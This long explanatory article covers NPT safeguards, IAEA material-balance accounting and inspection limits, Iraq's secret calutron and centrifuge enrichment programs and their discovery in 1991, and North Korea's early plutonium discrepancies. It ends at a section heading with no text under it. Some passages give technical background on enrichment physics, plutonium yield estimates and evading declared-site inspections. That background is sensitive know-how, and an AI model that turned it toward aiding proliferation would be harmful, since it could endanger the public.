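# Covert nuclear programs by NPT parties and the evolution of IAEA safeguards

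## What did NPT parties promise, and how was it checked before 1991?

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member state but five gives up nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body founded in 1957 that promotes nuclear energy and works to prevent its use in weapons. Their accounting, measurement, surveillance and inspection are together called safeguards.

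Most parties have kept the promise. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria ran secret nuclear programs while inspectors visited their declared sites, and Romania, South Korea and Egypt carried out smaller undeclared experiments. The Vienna disarmament research center VCDNP (2022) counted six formal cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year. Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared and did not inspect the rest of its territory.

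### The treaty's terms

The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970. Its text, published by UNODA as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five such parties. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

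Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Under Article III, it accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever these take place under its control. It has to start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the time it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

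In return, the non-nuclear states got Article IV. Under it, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and agree to trade equipment, materials and know-how as fully as possible. The treaty does not ban enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two processes that yield bomb material. A state may do either if it declares the work and does not intend to build a weapon.

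Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it itself decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of what those events are. A party's safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as its membership in the treaty, so withdrawal can also end inspections.

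### Two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235. The two isotopes are chemically alike, so plants separate them by their very small difference in mass, today usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The same type of machine can reach all these levels, so a country that lawfully builds a plant to make reactor fuel also moves closer to being able to make a bomb.

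Plutonium barely exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor, where U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. They must do this behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. This route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but the reactor can be a declared one. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), inspectors had to rule out from the start that an operator was putting undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium that appeared in no record.

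The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much nuclear material matters. This is the amount from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, and it is set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. The thresholds are higher for material that a state would have to process further, at 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tons of natural uranium. These amounts allow for losses during conversion and manufacture. Carlson and his co-authors warn against confusing them with critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction.

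### Keeping the books on uranium

Article III left the details to a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA. In April 1970 the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body (35 states today), set up a committee to draft a model agreement, and nearly 50 states took part. The committee finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 meetings by Carlson and colleagues' count. Its model is set out in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, its document number. An agreement based on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

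Before comprehensive safeguards agreements were introduced, agreements covered only particular reactors, fuel loads or shipments, and a state could lawfully keep other material outside them. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, still have safeguards of the older kind.

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, it sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material subject to safeguards. It also provides design information for each facility, which inspectors may verify on site. Under the model agreement, the state provides this information for a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", wording loose enough that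 a state could build for some time before telling the IAEA. These procedures do not cover uranium still in the mine or the ore mill. Full accounting begins once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

From then on the work resembles a financial audit, a comparison that the IAEA Bulletin (1999), the agency's magazine, also draws. The IAEA and the state divide each facility into one or more material balance areas, zones in which they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator records every change, and the state reports these changes to Vienna, normally within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator stops to take a physical inventory. The sum is then simple:

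*material unaccounted for = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory*

Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 500 kg of uranium, takes in 1,000 kg and ships out 900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the count comes to 597 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken them. No plant measures perfectly, so a small gap does not by itself prove theft. The IAEA therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

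Inspectors check the operator's numbers for this sum. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports. They count separate items, such as reactor fuel assemblies, and check them with radiation detectors. They weigh powders, liquids and gases and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storage halls show whether anyone has moved material, and the IAEA examines used seals at its headquarters for signs of tampering.

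The stated objective of safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of early discovery. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA worked out how an operator might remove material and cover it up, then looked for the anomalies that each method would leave. Inspectors were not expected to catch a diversion in progress. The IAEA also does not have to show that missing material went into a bomb. The model agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well, so an amount that the state cannot explain is enough to raise the matter.

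### Correct and complete

An audit of this kind tests whether a declaration is correct. If a state declares 600 kg at the fuel plant and inspectors find 600 kg, the declaration is correct. But if the state has another 50 kg in a building it never listed, the declaration is incomplete, and the audit will not detect this because the plant's figures still balance.

Safeguards partly addressed this problem. The IAEA assumed that a state seeking a weapon would have hidden facilities, and it designed its procedures to detect material moving between those and declared ones. A hidden program that had its own uranium and exchanged nothing with declared sites would leave no such transfers to detect. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, conceded in the IAEA Bulletin that traditional safeguards "tacitly assumed" that the state had provided complete information.

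The rules for routine inspections made the assumption hard to test. Once the IAEA and the state have settled the arrangements for a facility, routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the facility's records. They normally give at least a week's notice, or 24 hours if the plant handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. The IAEA's model agreement also caps a state's total inspection time each year, allowing 50 days of one inspector's time for each reactor. The state may reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany those it accepts.

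The IAEA may also make special inspections, which go beyond the routine inspection effort, beyond the usual places and information, or both. It may make one to verify a state's report of an unusual event, such as a loss of material. It may also make one if it considers the information from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job. Special inspections can take inspectors to a site the state never declared.

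Before a special inspection, the IAEA and the state must consult, and the IAEA obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. In an urgent case, the Board may call on the state to act without delay and need not wait for the arbitrators. But neither the Board nor the inspectors can enter a site by force.

### From the inspector to the Security Council

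Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, the head of the IAEA, who must take it to the Board. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute, as VCDNP (2023) summarizes it, the Board then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance to it.

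The safeguards agreement adds a lower threshold for referral. The Board may also report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, so a state cannot avoid referral just by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. But this referral is optional, whereas the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, and the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

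The Board is a committee of governments that decides by vote. In September 2026, it referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral. They could be outvoted on the Board, but each has a veto in the Security Council. The veto matters because the Council is the only body in this process that can impose sanctions on a state or authorize military action, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

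### Why inspectors stayed at declared sites

The second paragraph of the model agreement gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that one government proposed during the drafting to limit inspection to material a state had reported, but the committee rejected the idea. For the next twenty years, she argues, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities for practical reasons rather than legal ones.

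Rockwood spent her career interpreting these powers and was defending them when some governments disputed them. The rejected proposal is still strong evidence for her reading, and so is the special inspection clause, which would make little sense if undeclared places were off limits. But the text also gave some support to the custom of inspecting only what states declared. The detailed procedures are nearly all about declared facilities, and the technical conclusion required of inspectors covers material balance areas, which exist only where a state has declared something. Rockwood concedes that the tools for finding undeclared material were limited, and that before 1991 people commonly but wrongly believed the IAEA had no authority to look for it. The agency had the right to question whether a declaration was complete but very little experience of doing so.

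This suited the states that wrote the rules. Under the treaty, the IAEA must not hamper their economic or technological development. Under the model agreement, inspectors must also avoid undue interference, protect commercial secrets, and keep information requests and routine visits to the minimum needed. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states had to accept inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states later volunteered facilities of their own choosing, partly so that they would experience some of the burden that inspection places on an operator.

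A search for hidden plants would have gone much further. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the period that "a kind of international police organization", with inspectors roaming through sovereign states, was universally unacceptable and that no one had proposed it. The IAEA also doubted that a search would work, because it thought inspectors could not detect a wholly separate program with the methods they had then.

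The IAEA also expected governments, which had satellites and spies, to pass on any signs of a violation they saw so that inspectors could follow up. Detecting a plant that had no link to declared material therefore depended on another state looking in the right place, recognizing what it saw and deciding to share it. The IAEA worked this way until 1991, when its inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons program after the Gulf War.

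## How did Iraq run a secret enrichment program beside inspected buildings?

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research center, Tuwaitha, just south of Baghdad, twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspection teams, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities made up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists were building machines elsewhere at Tuwaitha to enrich uranium for a bomb.

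### From Osirak to enrichment

In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start, believing Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Jafar Dhia Jaffar, the British-trained physicist who later ran the weapons program, insisted to inspectors that Iraq had followed every safeguards rule at the reactor. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), both veterans of the 1991 inspections, considered Iraq's real intentions for the reactor unknown. Iraq later admitted that its scientists had calculated in 1979 how much plutonium the reactor could yield. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, gives their result as at most 2 kg a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that, and Israeli estimates were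 about four times as high, which is roughly one significant quantity a year.

Iraq tried to replace the reactor, could not find a seller, and began designing its own in secret. By the late 1980s it had shifted most of its effort to enrichment. Jaffar told inspectors that Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment program without the Israeli attack. That account suited him because it made the program look like a response to aggression. Iraqi scientists had been assessing enrichment methods before the raid, and Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the program, told Albright that related work began in the 1970s. Gsponer (2001) wrote in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had already concluded in 1979 which method Iraq had chosen. Iraq was therefore interested in enrichment before the raid, which probably led it to spend more on the work, speed it up and keep it secret.

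In late 1981 an Iraqi review of enrichment methods ranked electromagnetic isotope separation first and gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers, second. The reviewers thought centrifuges were too difficult.

### How electromagnetic separation works

The machine starts with uranium tetrachloride, a compound that operators vaporize and give an electric charge. An electric field accelerates the charged uranium atoms into a beam, and a large magnet bends the beam into a circle. Lighter atoms turn more tightly. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius of the circle grows with the square root of the mass, so:

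*radius of U-235 path ÷ radius of U-238 path = √(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.994*

Iraq's largest machines had a beam radius of 1.2 meters. At that size, the paths of the two uranium isotopes differ by about 7.5 mm in radius, so after half a turn the beams land about 15 mm apart, in separate pockets. Real beams spread and overlap, increasingly so as the current rises. Iraq therefore planned two stages, with large machines enriching uranium to 18% and smaller ones enriching that product to 93%.

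Albright calculated that one large machine with four beams, performing as designed, would collect about 2 kg of uranium a month. With natural uranium as feed, only about 14 grams of that would be U-235. Seventy machines would collect almost 12 kg of U-235 in a year.

The United States used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and gave them up once gaseous diffusion worked. They need huge magnets, a lot of electricity and many operators, who have to stop each machine to recover the enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider the older method a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

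But the method was obsolete mainly because it was expensive, and Iraq was not trying to sell reactor fuel at a profit. It had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it idle. The United States had declassified much of the technology, and export control lists did not cover the main equipment. The machines had no fast-moving parts, and one could break down without stopping the rest. Iraqi engineers added computer controls that the Americans had lacked in the 1940s. For the magnets, which weighed over 50 tons each, Iraq ordered iron castings from Europe in a shape too crude to arouse suspicion and machined them at home.

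### Next door to the inspectors

Iraq first separated uranium at Tuwaitha in January 1986, and in the spring of 1988 four larger machines began enriching it in building 80. The machines used uranium that Iraq had never reported, so its accounts of the declared material still balanced. Iraq later admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of this unreported natural uranium, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some extracted from Iraqi phosphate ore at a fertilizer plant.

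Inspectors had little occasion to enter building 80. A Brookhaven National Laboratory history, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), attributes the failure to detect the program chiefly to the safeguards agreement's limits on access and information. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but according to Davis and Kay, it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record of any NPT party giving it grounds to do so in Iraq. The agency's leadership also had a policy at the time against working with intelligence services.

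Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, argued in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had then had the wider powers the agency gained in 1997. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, because inspectors were already visiting the site. It is less clear that the same powers would have led them to Iraq's production plant at Tarmiya, which they had never visited.

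Iraq also cheated inside an inspected facility. From 1988 its scientists put uranium into a dummy fuel bundle meant for display and irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor. They separated about 3 grams of plutonium from it, and another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. IAEA reports excerpted in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* put the total at about 5 grams. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium, but Iraqi chemists learned how to reprocess irradiated fuel through these experiments.

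### Tarmiya, the centrifuges and the weapon

In April 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to construct the buildings for a full-scale enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant was to hold 70 large separators and 20 small ones. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant would use. It also left out the fences and air defenses that would have marked the site as important, although the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km to the northwest, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other.

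By September 1990, Tarmiya had only eight separators, and they ran badly. Ion sources short-circuited, and components were poorly made. In November, their best month, the separators produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, which Albright estimates was 5% of the design output. Iraq declared a total output of about 640 grams at an average of 7.2% from Tuwaitha and 685 grams at about 4% from Tarmiya. Only 7.3 grams of this was highly enriched. Hamza said the staff made those grams in 1989 to quiet critics of Jaffar's delayed project, and the production records fit his account, since the program made no more afterwards.

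A rival group under another scientist, Mahdi al Ubeidy, had meanwhile moved from Tuwaitha to a new site at Rashdiya, on Baghdad's northern edge, where it began work on centrifuges in 1987. It started with an old, published American design and made slow progress. In August 1988 a German centrifuge expert, Bruno Stemmler, came to Baghdad with staff of the firm H+H Metalform and handed over secret drawings of better machines. He and two other Germans supplied classified reports, parts and hands-on help. Iraqi trainees at a German company also slipped into closed areas and copied the layout of the pipes between centrifuges.

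With this help the group got a single carbon-fiber centrifuge to work. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, rates it at about 2 separative work units (SWU, a measure of enrichment effort) a year. A kilogram of weapons-usable uranium takes roughly 200 SWU, so the machine would have needed about a century to produce that much. Iraq planned a plant with 1,000 centrifuges and hoped to open it in 1994. At the same rate per machine, the plant would have produced about 10 kg a year.

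Iraq says it formally decided in 1988 to build nuclear weapons and aimed to have the first by the summer of 1991. It chose an implosion design, in which shaped explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction. A center at Al Atheer was to develop and produce the weapons. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 cm across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead of 70 to 80 cm.

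Davis and Kay estimate that the nuclear program employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and labor were worth perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years. Dillon and Baute, writing in 2001 with access to many more Iraqi documents, gave only a lower bound, "certainly in excess of three billion dollars". Albright estimates that the enrichment work alone cost more than $1 billion.

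### The discovery in 1991

On 3 April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare everything it had for making nuclear weapons, let the IAEA inspect it, and give it up. A new UN Special Commission had the same role as the IAEA for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and helped the agency with the nuclear side. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no weapons-usable nuclear material. This was plainly false, since the IAEA had been checking Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel for years. A second declaration on 27 April covered little beyond what the agency already knew.

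The first team reached Iraq on 14 May. Coalition bombers had wrecked Tuwaitha, but the inspectors found most of the declared nuclear material, including used reactor fuel that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the air raids and readily pointed out. The inspectors had more trouble working out what the suspect buildings had been for, because somebody had stripped them, demolished some further after the bombing and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide their purpose. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far too large for the stated purpose, and took photographs.

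While the team was there, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the team left, Iraqi crews dug up large discs near Tuwaitha and drove them away. Veterans of the American calutron program of the Second World War studied the pictures of Tarmiya. The power supply made sense if the building had housed calutrons, and the discs were their magnets.

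The second team set out to find the discs. On 23 June it arrived at an army camp at Abu Ghraib, where guards refused it entry. From outside the fence, the inspectors could hear heavy vehicles starting up. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty. Until then, the inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of each visit.

On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove some 30 km around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment, much of it only partly covered. Iraqi security men fired warning shots, stopped the photographers and searched them, but did not get the film. When the team asked to inspect the convoy, Iraq assembled a different set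 of trucks and let the inspectors spend two days examining those.

The pictures ended Iraq's denials about enrichment. Iraq submitted a new declaration on 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council and while IAEA Director General Hans Blix was in Baghdad on a high-level UN mission. Iraq admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and to separating plutonium, but maintained that all of it was peaceful and complied with the NPT. The third team spent much of its visit in the desert checking buried magnets that Iraqi soldiers had tried and failed to blow up.

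Inspectors found proof of a nuclear weapons program in September. Acting on intelligence from member states, a team of 45 led by David Kay entered a building in central Baghdad on 23 September and found trunks of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers for about six hours and removed those on weapon design, but some inspectors had already hidden documents in their clothes. One was a progress report on Al Atheer that identified it as the site where Iraq would develop and make its bombs. The next day the team searched the headquarters of the program, code-named Petrochemical-3, and refused to hand over what it found. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the parking lot until 28 September, while television crews watched and the team read documents by phone to its own headquarters. On 21 October Iraq admitted what Al Atheer was for.

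### The crash plan and Kamel's defection

Iraq still did not disclose its most urgent project. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, its leaders had ordered engineers to extract the highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The plan was to enrich some of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges and build a bomb within six months. IAEA inspections were also about six months apart, so if Iraq had started soon after one visit, inspectors might have had little time to react at the next. The project was several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors accounted for all the fuel and had removed it from Iraq by February 1994, without knowing of the plan to use it.

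The inspectors learned of it in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk and rushed to talk first. It invited the inspectors back, disclosed the crash plan, confirmed that Rashdiya was the centrifuge site and admitted that its weapon design had advanced much further than it had said. Officials took the team to a chicken farm and showed them a cache of documents, which they claimed Kamel had hidden from the government. The IAEA did not believe this but chose not to dispute it while Iraq was still handing over documents. Iraq turned over more than 500,000 pages, by Albright's count, and 17 tonnes of special steel for centrifuges. Kamel added little about the nuclear program when inspectors met him in Amman.

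By then, inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years with rights that no state would grant voluntarily. They had mapped most of the program on their own and had suspected Rashdiya, but they learned of the crash plan only because a top Iraqi official defected.

### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Davis and Kay wrote in 1992 that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material, which means between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if counted from the January 1991 bombing. They thought Tarmiya could have made 15 to 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year at its design performance, but conceded that nobody knew whether Iraq would have reached it. Dillon and Baute expected about 20 kg a year from both plants together, enough for one implosion weapon. They added that Iraq could have more than tripled this by feeding the plants low-enriched uranium, which it tried and failed to buy.

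Albright arrives at much the same dates for the first bomb's worth of enriched uranium, 1992 with low-enriched feed or mid-1993 without it, but treats them as the earliest possible. He found from monthly progress reports seized in Baghdad that the early estimates rested on a misunderstanding. Iraqi officials had told inspectors that their Tuwaitha machines had an "availability" of 35%, and the inspectors took this to mean that the machines ran at full output 35% of the time. The Iraqis meant the share of each run spent collecting uranium, however little they collected. The machines had reached their design output only about 15% of the time in 1990. Albright therefore thinks the first bomb's worth would probably have come at least a year or two after the earliest dates. His figures deserve more weight because they rest on Iraq's own working records rather than on what its officials said in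 1991.

The crash plan could have produced a bomb sooner because it needed no enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors concluded that Iraq might have finished one device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining technical problems. The device would have been too big for Iraq's missiles, and Iraq had no material of its own to keep making more.

### The false alarm of 2002–2003

By October 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons-usable material in any meaningful amount. Its inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for almost four years. In an October 2002 revision of his paper, Albright had no evidence that Iraq had obtained bomb material, but wrote that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" about "steady progress toward nuclear weapons".

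The American and British governments went further and claimed that Iraq had revived its program. They pointed to high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for centrifuges, and to papers describing a sale of uranium by Niger. Democracy Now! (2003) reported that President George W. Bush cited the tubes in two major speeches.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could test these claims. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records 237 inspections at 148 locations by 17 March 2003, nearly all without notice. The inspectors concluded that the Niger papers were forgeries. Everything they found about the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation that it wanted them for rockets. Less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked for the company that had succeeded their group, and Iraqi industry had decayed. Mohamed ElBaradei,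 by then Director General, told the Security Council on 7 March that there was no evidence or plausible indication of a revived program. The agency wanted another two to three months before giving "credible assurance" of that, but it had to withdraw its staff on 17 March because an invasion was imminent.

A finding of "no evidence" was much stronger in 2003 than in the 1980s because inspectors could now enter any building in the country and compare what they saw with a decade of captured documents. Earlier inspectors had seen only part of one site, by appointment. Washington and London still discounted the result. Hymans (2014) attributes this partly to a change in 1999, when the Security Council replaced the Special Commission with a body of international civil servants modeled on the IAEA's own team, which the two governments were less inclined to heed. Iraq had also lied to inspectors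 for years, so its denials had little credibility even when they were true.

After the invasion, the United States sent its own Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Its first leader was David Kay, who had been held in the Baghdad parking lot in 1991. Kay said of the prewar claims, "We were all wrong." According to Baute, nothing the group had found by June 2004 contradicted the IAEA's assessment.

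## How did inspectors catch North Korea, and why did that not stop it?

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material under the treaty until May 1992. By then it had a mostly built reprocessing plant and a working reactor suited to making plutonium, and it had separated some plutonium. Inspectors began to find errors in its declaration within about two months, but North Korea went on to test a bomb in 2006.

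### The years before inspections

US intelligence noticed the reactor in the early or mid-1980s, while North Korea was building it at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. Washington pressed Moscow, and Moscow pressed North Korea to join the treaty. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, repeats the widely reported account that the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. (DPRK is short for the country's official name.)

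North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. During the delay, the country demanded inspections of American bases in South Korea, among other things, in return for complying. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) quotes the historian Radchenko's view that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, wanted to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible".

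The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it needed no enrichment plant, and it resembled those Britain had used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first bombs. Specialists call it the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, but plutonium production depends on its heat output, which was about 25 megawatts. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, uses a rule of 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If the reactor ran at full power 80% of the time, which he thought was about its limit:

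*25 MW × 365 days × 0.8 × 0.9 g ≈ 6.6 kg of plutonium a year*

In its initial report of 4 May 1992, North Korea listed this reactor, two much larger ones under construction and an unfinished plant, six stories high and 180 meters long, that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Hans Blix toured the plant that month and said it would count as a reprocessing plant once complete. North Korea claimed the plant had run only once, in the spring of 1990, and had recovered about 90 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. It also admitted to separating a few grams in 1975 from fuel irradiated in a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

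At first the North Koreans were very open. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that their foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, promised the IAEA could "see anything it likes", even sites missing from the country's declaration. Plant staff let inspectors take samples, and when inspectors asked for some of the most radioactive waste, the staff improvised a way to reach it. They probably had not realized how much a laboratory could learn from the samples.

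### Dating plutonium by its decay

Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes. One of them, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Workers remove the americium when they purify plutonium, so a fresh batch starts with almost none and then accumulates it at a known rate. A laboratory can work out the age of a batch from the ratio of the two:

*years since separation ≈ 14 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)*

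One year after separation, about 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, leaving 5 atoms of americium for every 95 of plutonium-241. About 9% has decayed after two years and 14% after three.

Inspectors had wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle newly purified plutonium. If North Korea had run the plant only in the spring of 1990, all the residue should have been about two years old in the summer of 1992. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States found signs of separate reprocessing runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel at least three times, according to IPPNW (2023), a federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons.

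The plutonium also did not match the waste. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and reprocessing does not change it. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain plutonium isotopes in the same proportions, but these did not. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch meant that North Korea must have had more plutonium and more waste than it had declared.

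North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

### Grams or kilograms?

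The samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not how much more. If the extra plutonium came from the research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the 5-megawatt reactor, it could have been several kilograms, perhaps enough for a bomb.

North Korea insisted that nearly all the original fuel was still in the larger reactor. But American officials said the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, and Albright estimated that operators could have unloaded at least half of its 50-tonne core in that time. From the isotopes in the IAEA's samples, he calculated that each tonne of fuel held a little under 0.3 kg of plutonium. The unloaded fuel would then have contained 7 to 14 kg, of which North Korea might have recovered 6 to 13 kg. Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* gives the State Department's estimate as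 6–8 kg and the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency's as 8–9 kg. All these figures assume that North Korea unloaded much of the core in 1989, when no inspectors were present. Albright warned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

### The hidden waste sites

Waste from separating plutonium could settle the question. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram separated leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. In the fall of 1992 the IAEA began receiving American satellite pictures, taken over many years, of two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have hidden such waste.

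One site was an outdoor storage area laid out much like the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the inspectors knew well. Later pictures showed that North Korean workers had covered it with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The other was a two-story building about 150 meters from the reprocessing plant, with trenches between them that could have held pipes. Workers had since piled earth around the lower floor, so the building seemed to have only one story. Two IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had a single story, and they saw only military equipment inside.

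Blix first asked to see both places under North Korea's standing invitation, because he thought this would be less dramatic than a formal demand. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites and that the IAEA was using information from a third party, the United States. The objection had some force, since the two countries were still enemies and the Americans had their own reasons to want to see inside North Korean military sites. IAEA officials answered that the samples had already raised doubts about the declaration, so they could not ignore the pictures, and that a state could not exempt a place from inspection by calling it military.

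On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. It was the IAEA's first such request for undeclared sites. Later that month the Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures in closed session. On 25 February it endorsed the request without a vote, called access "essential and urgent," and told Blix to report back within a month.

### A withdrawal suspended with one day left

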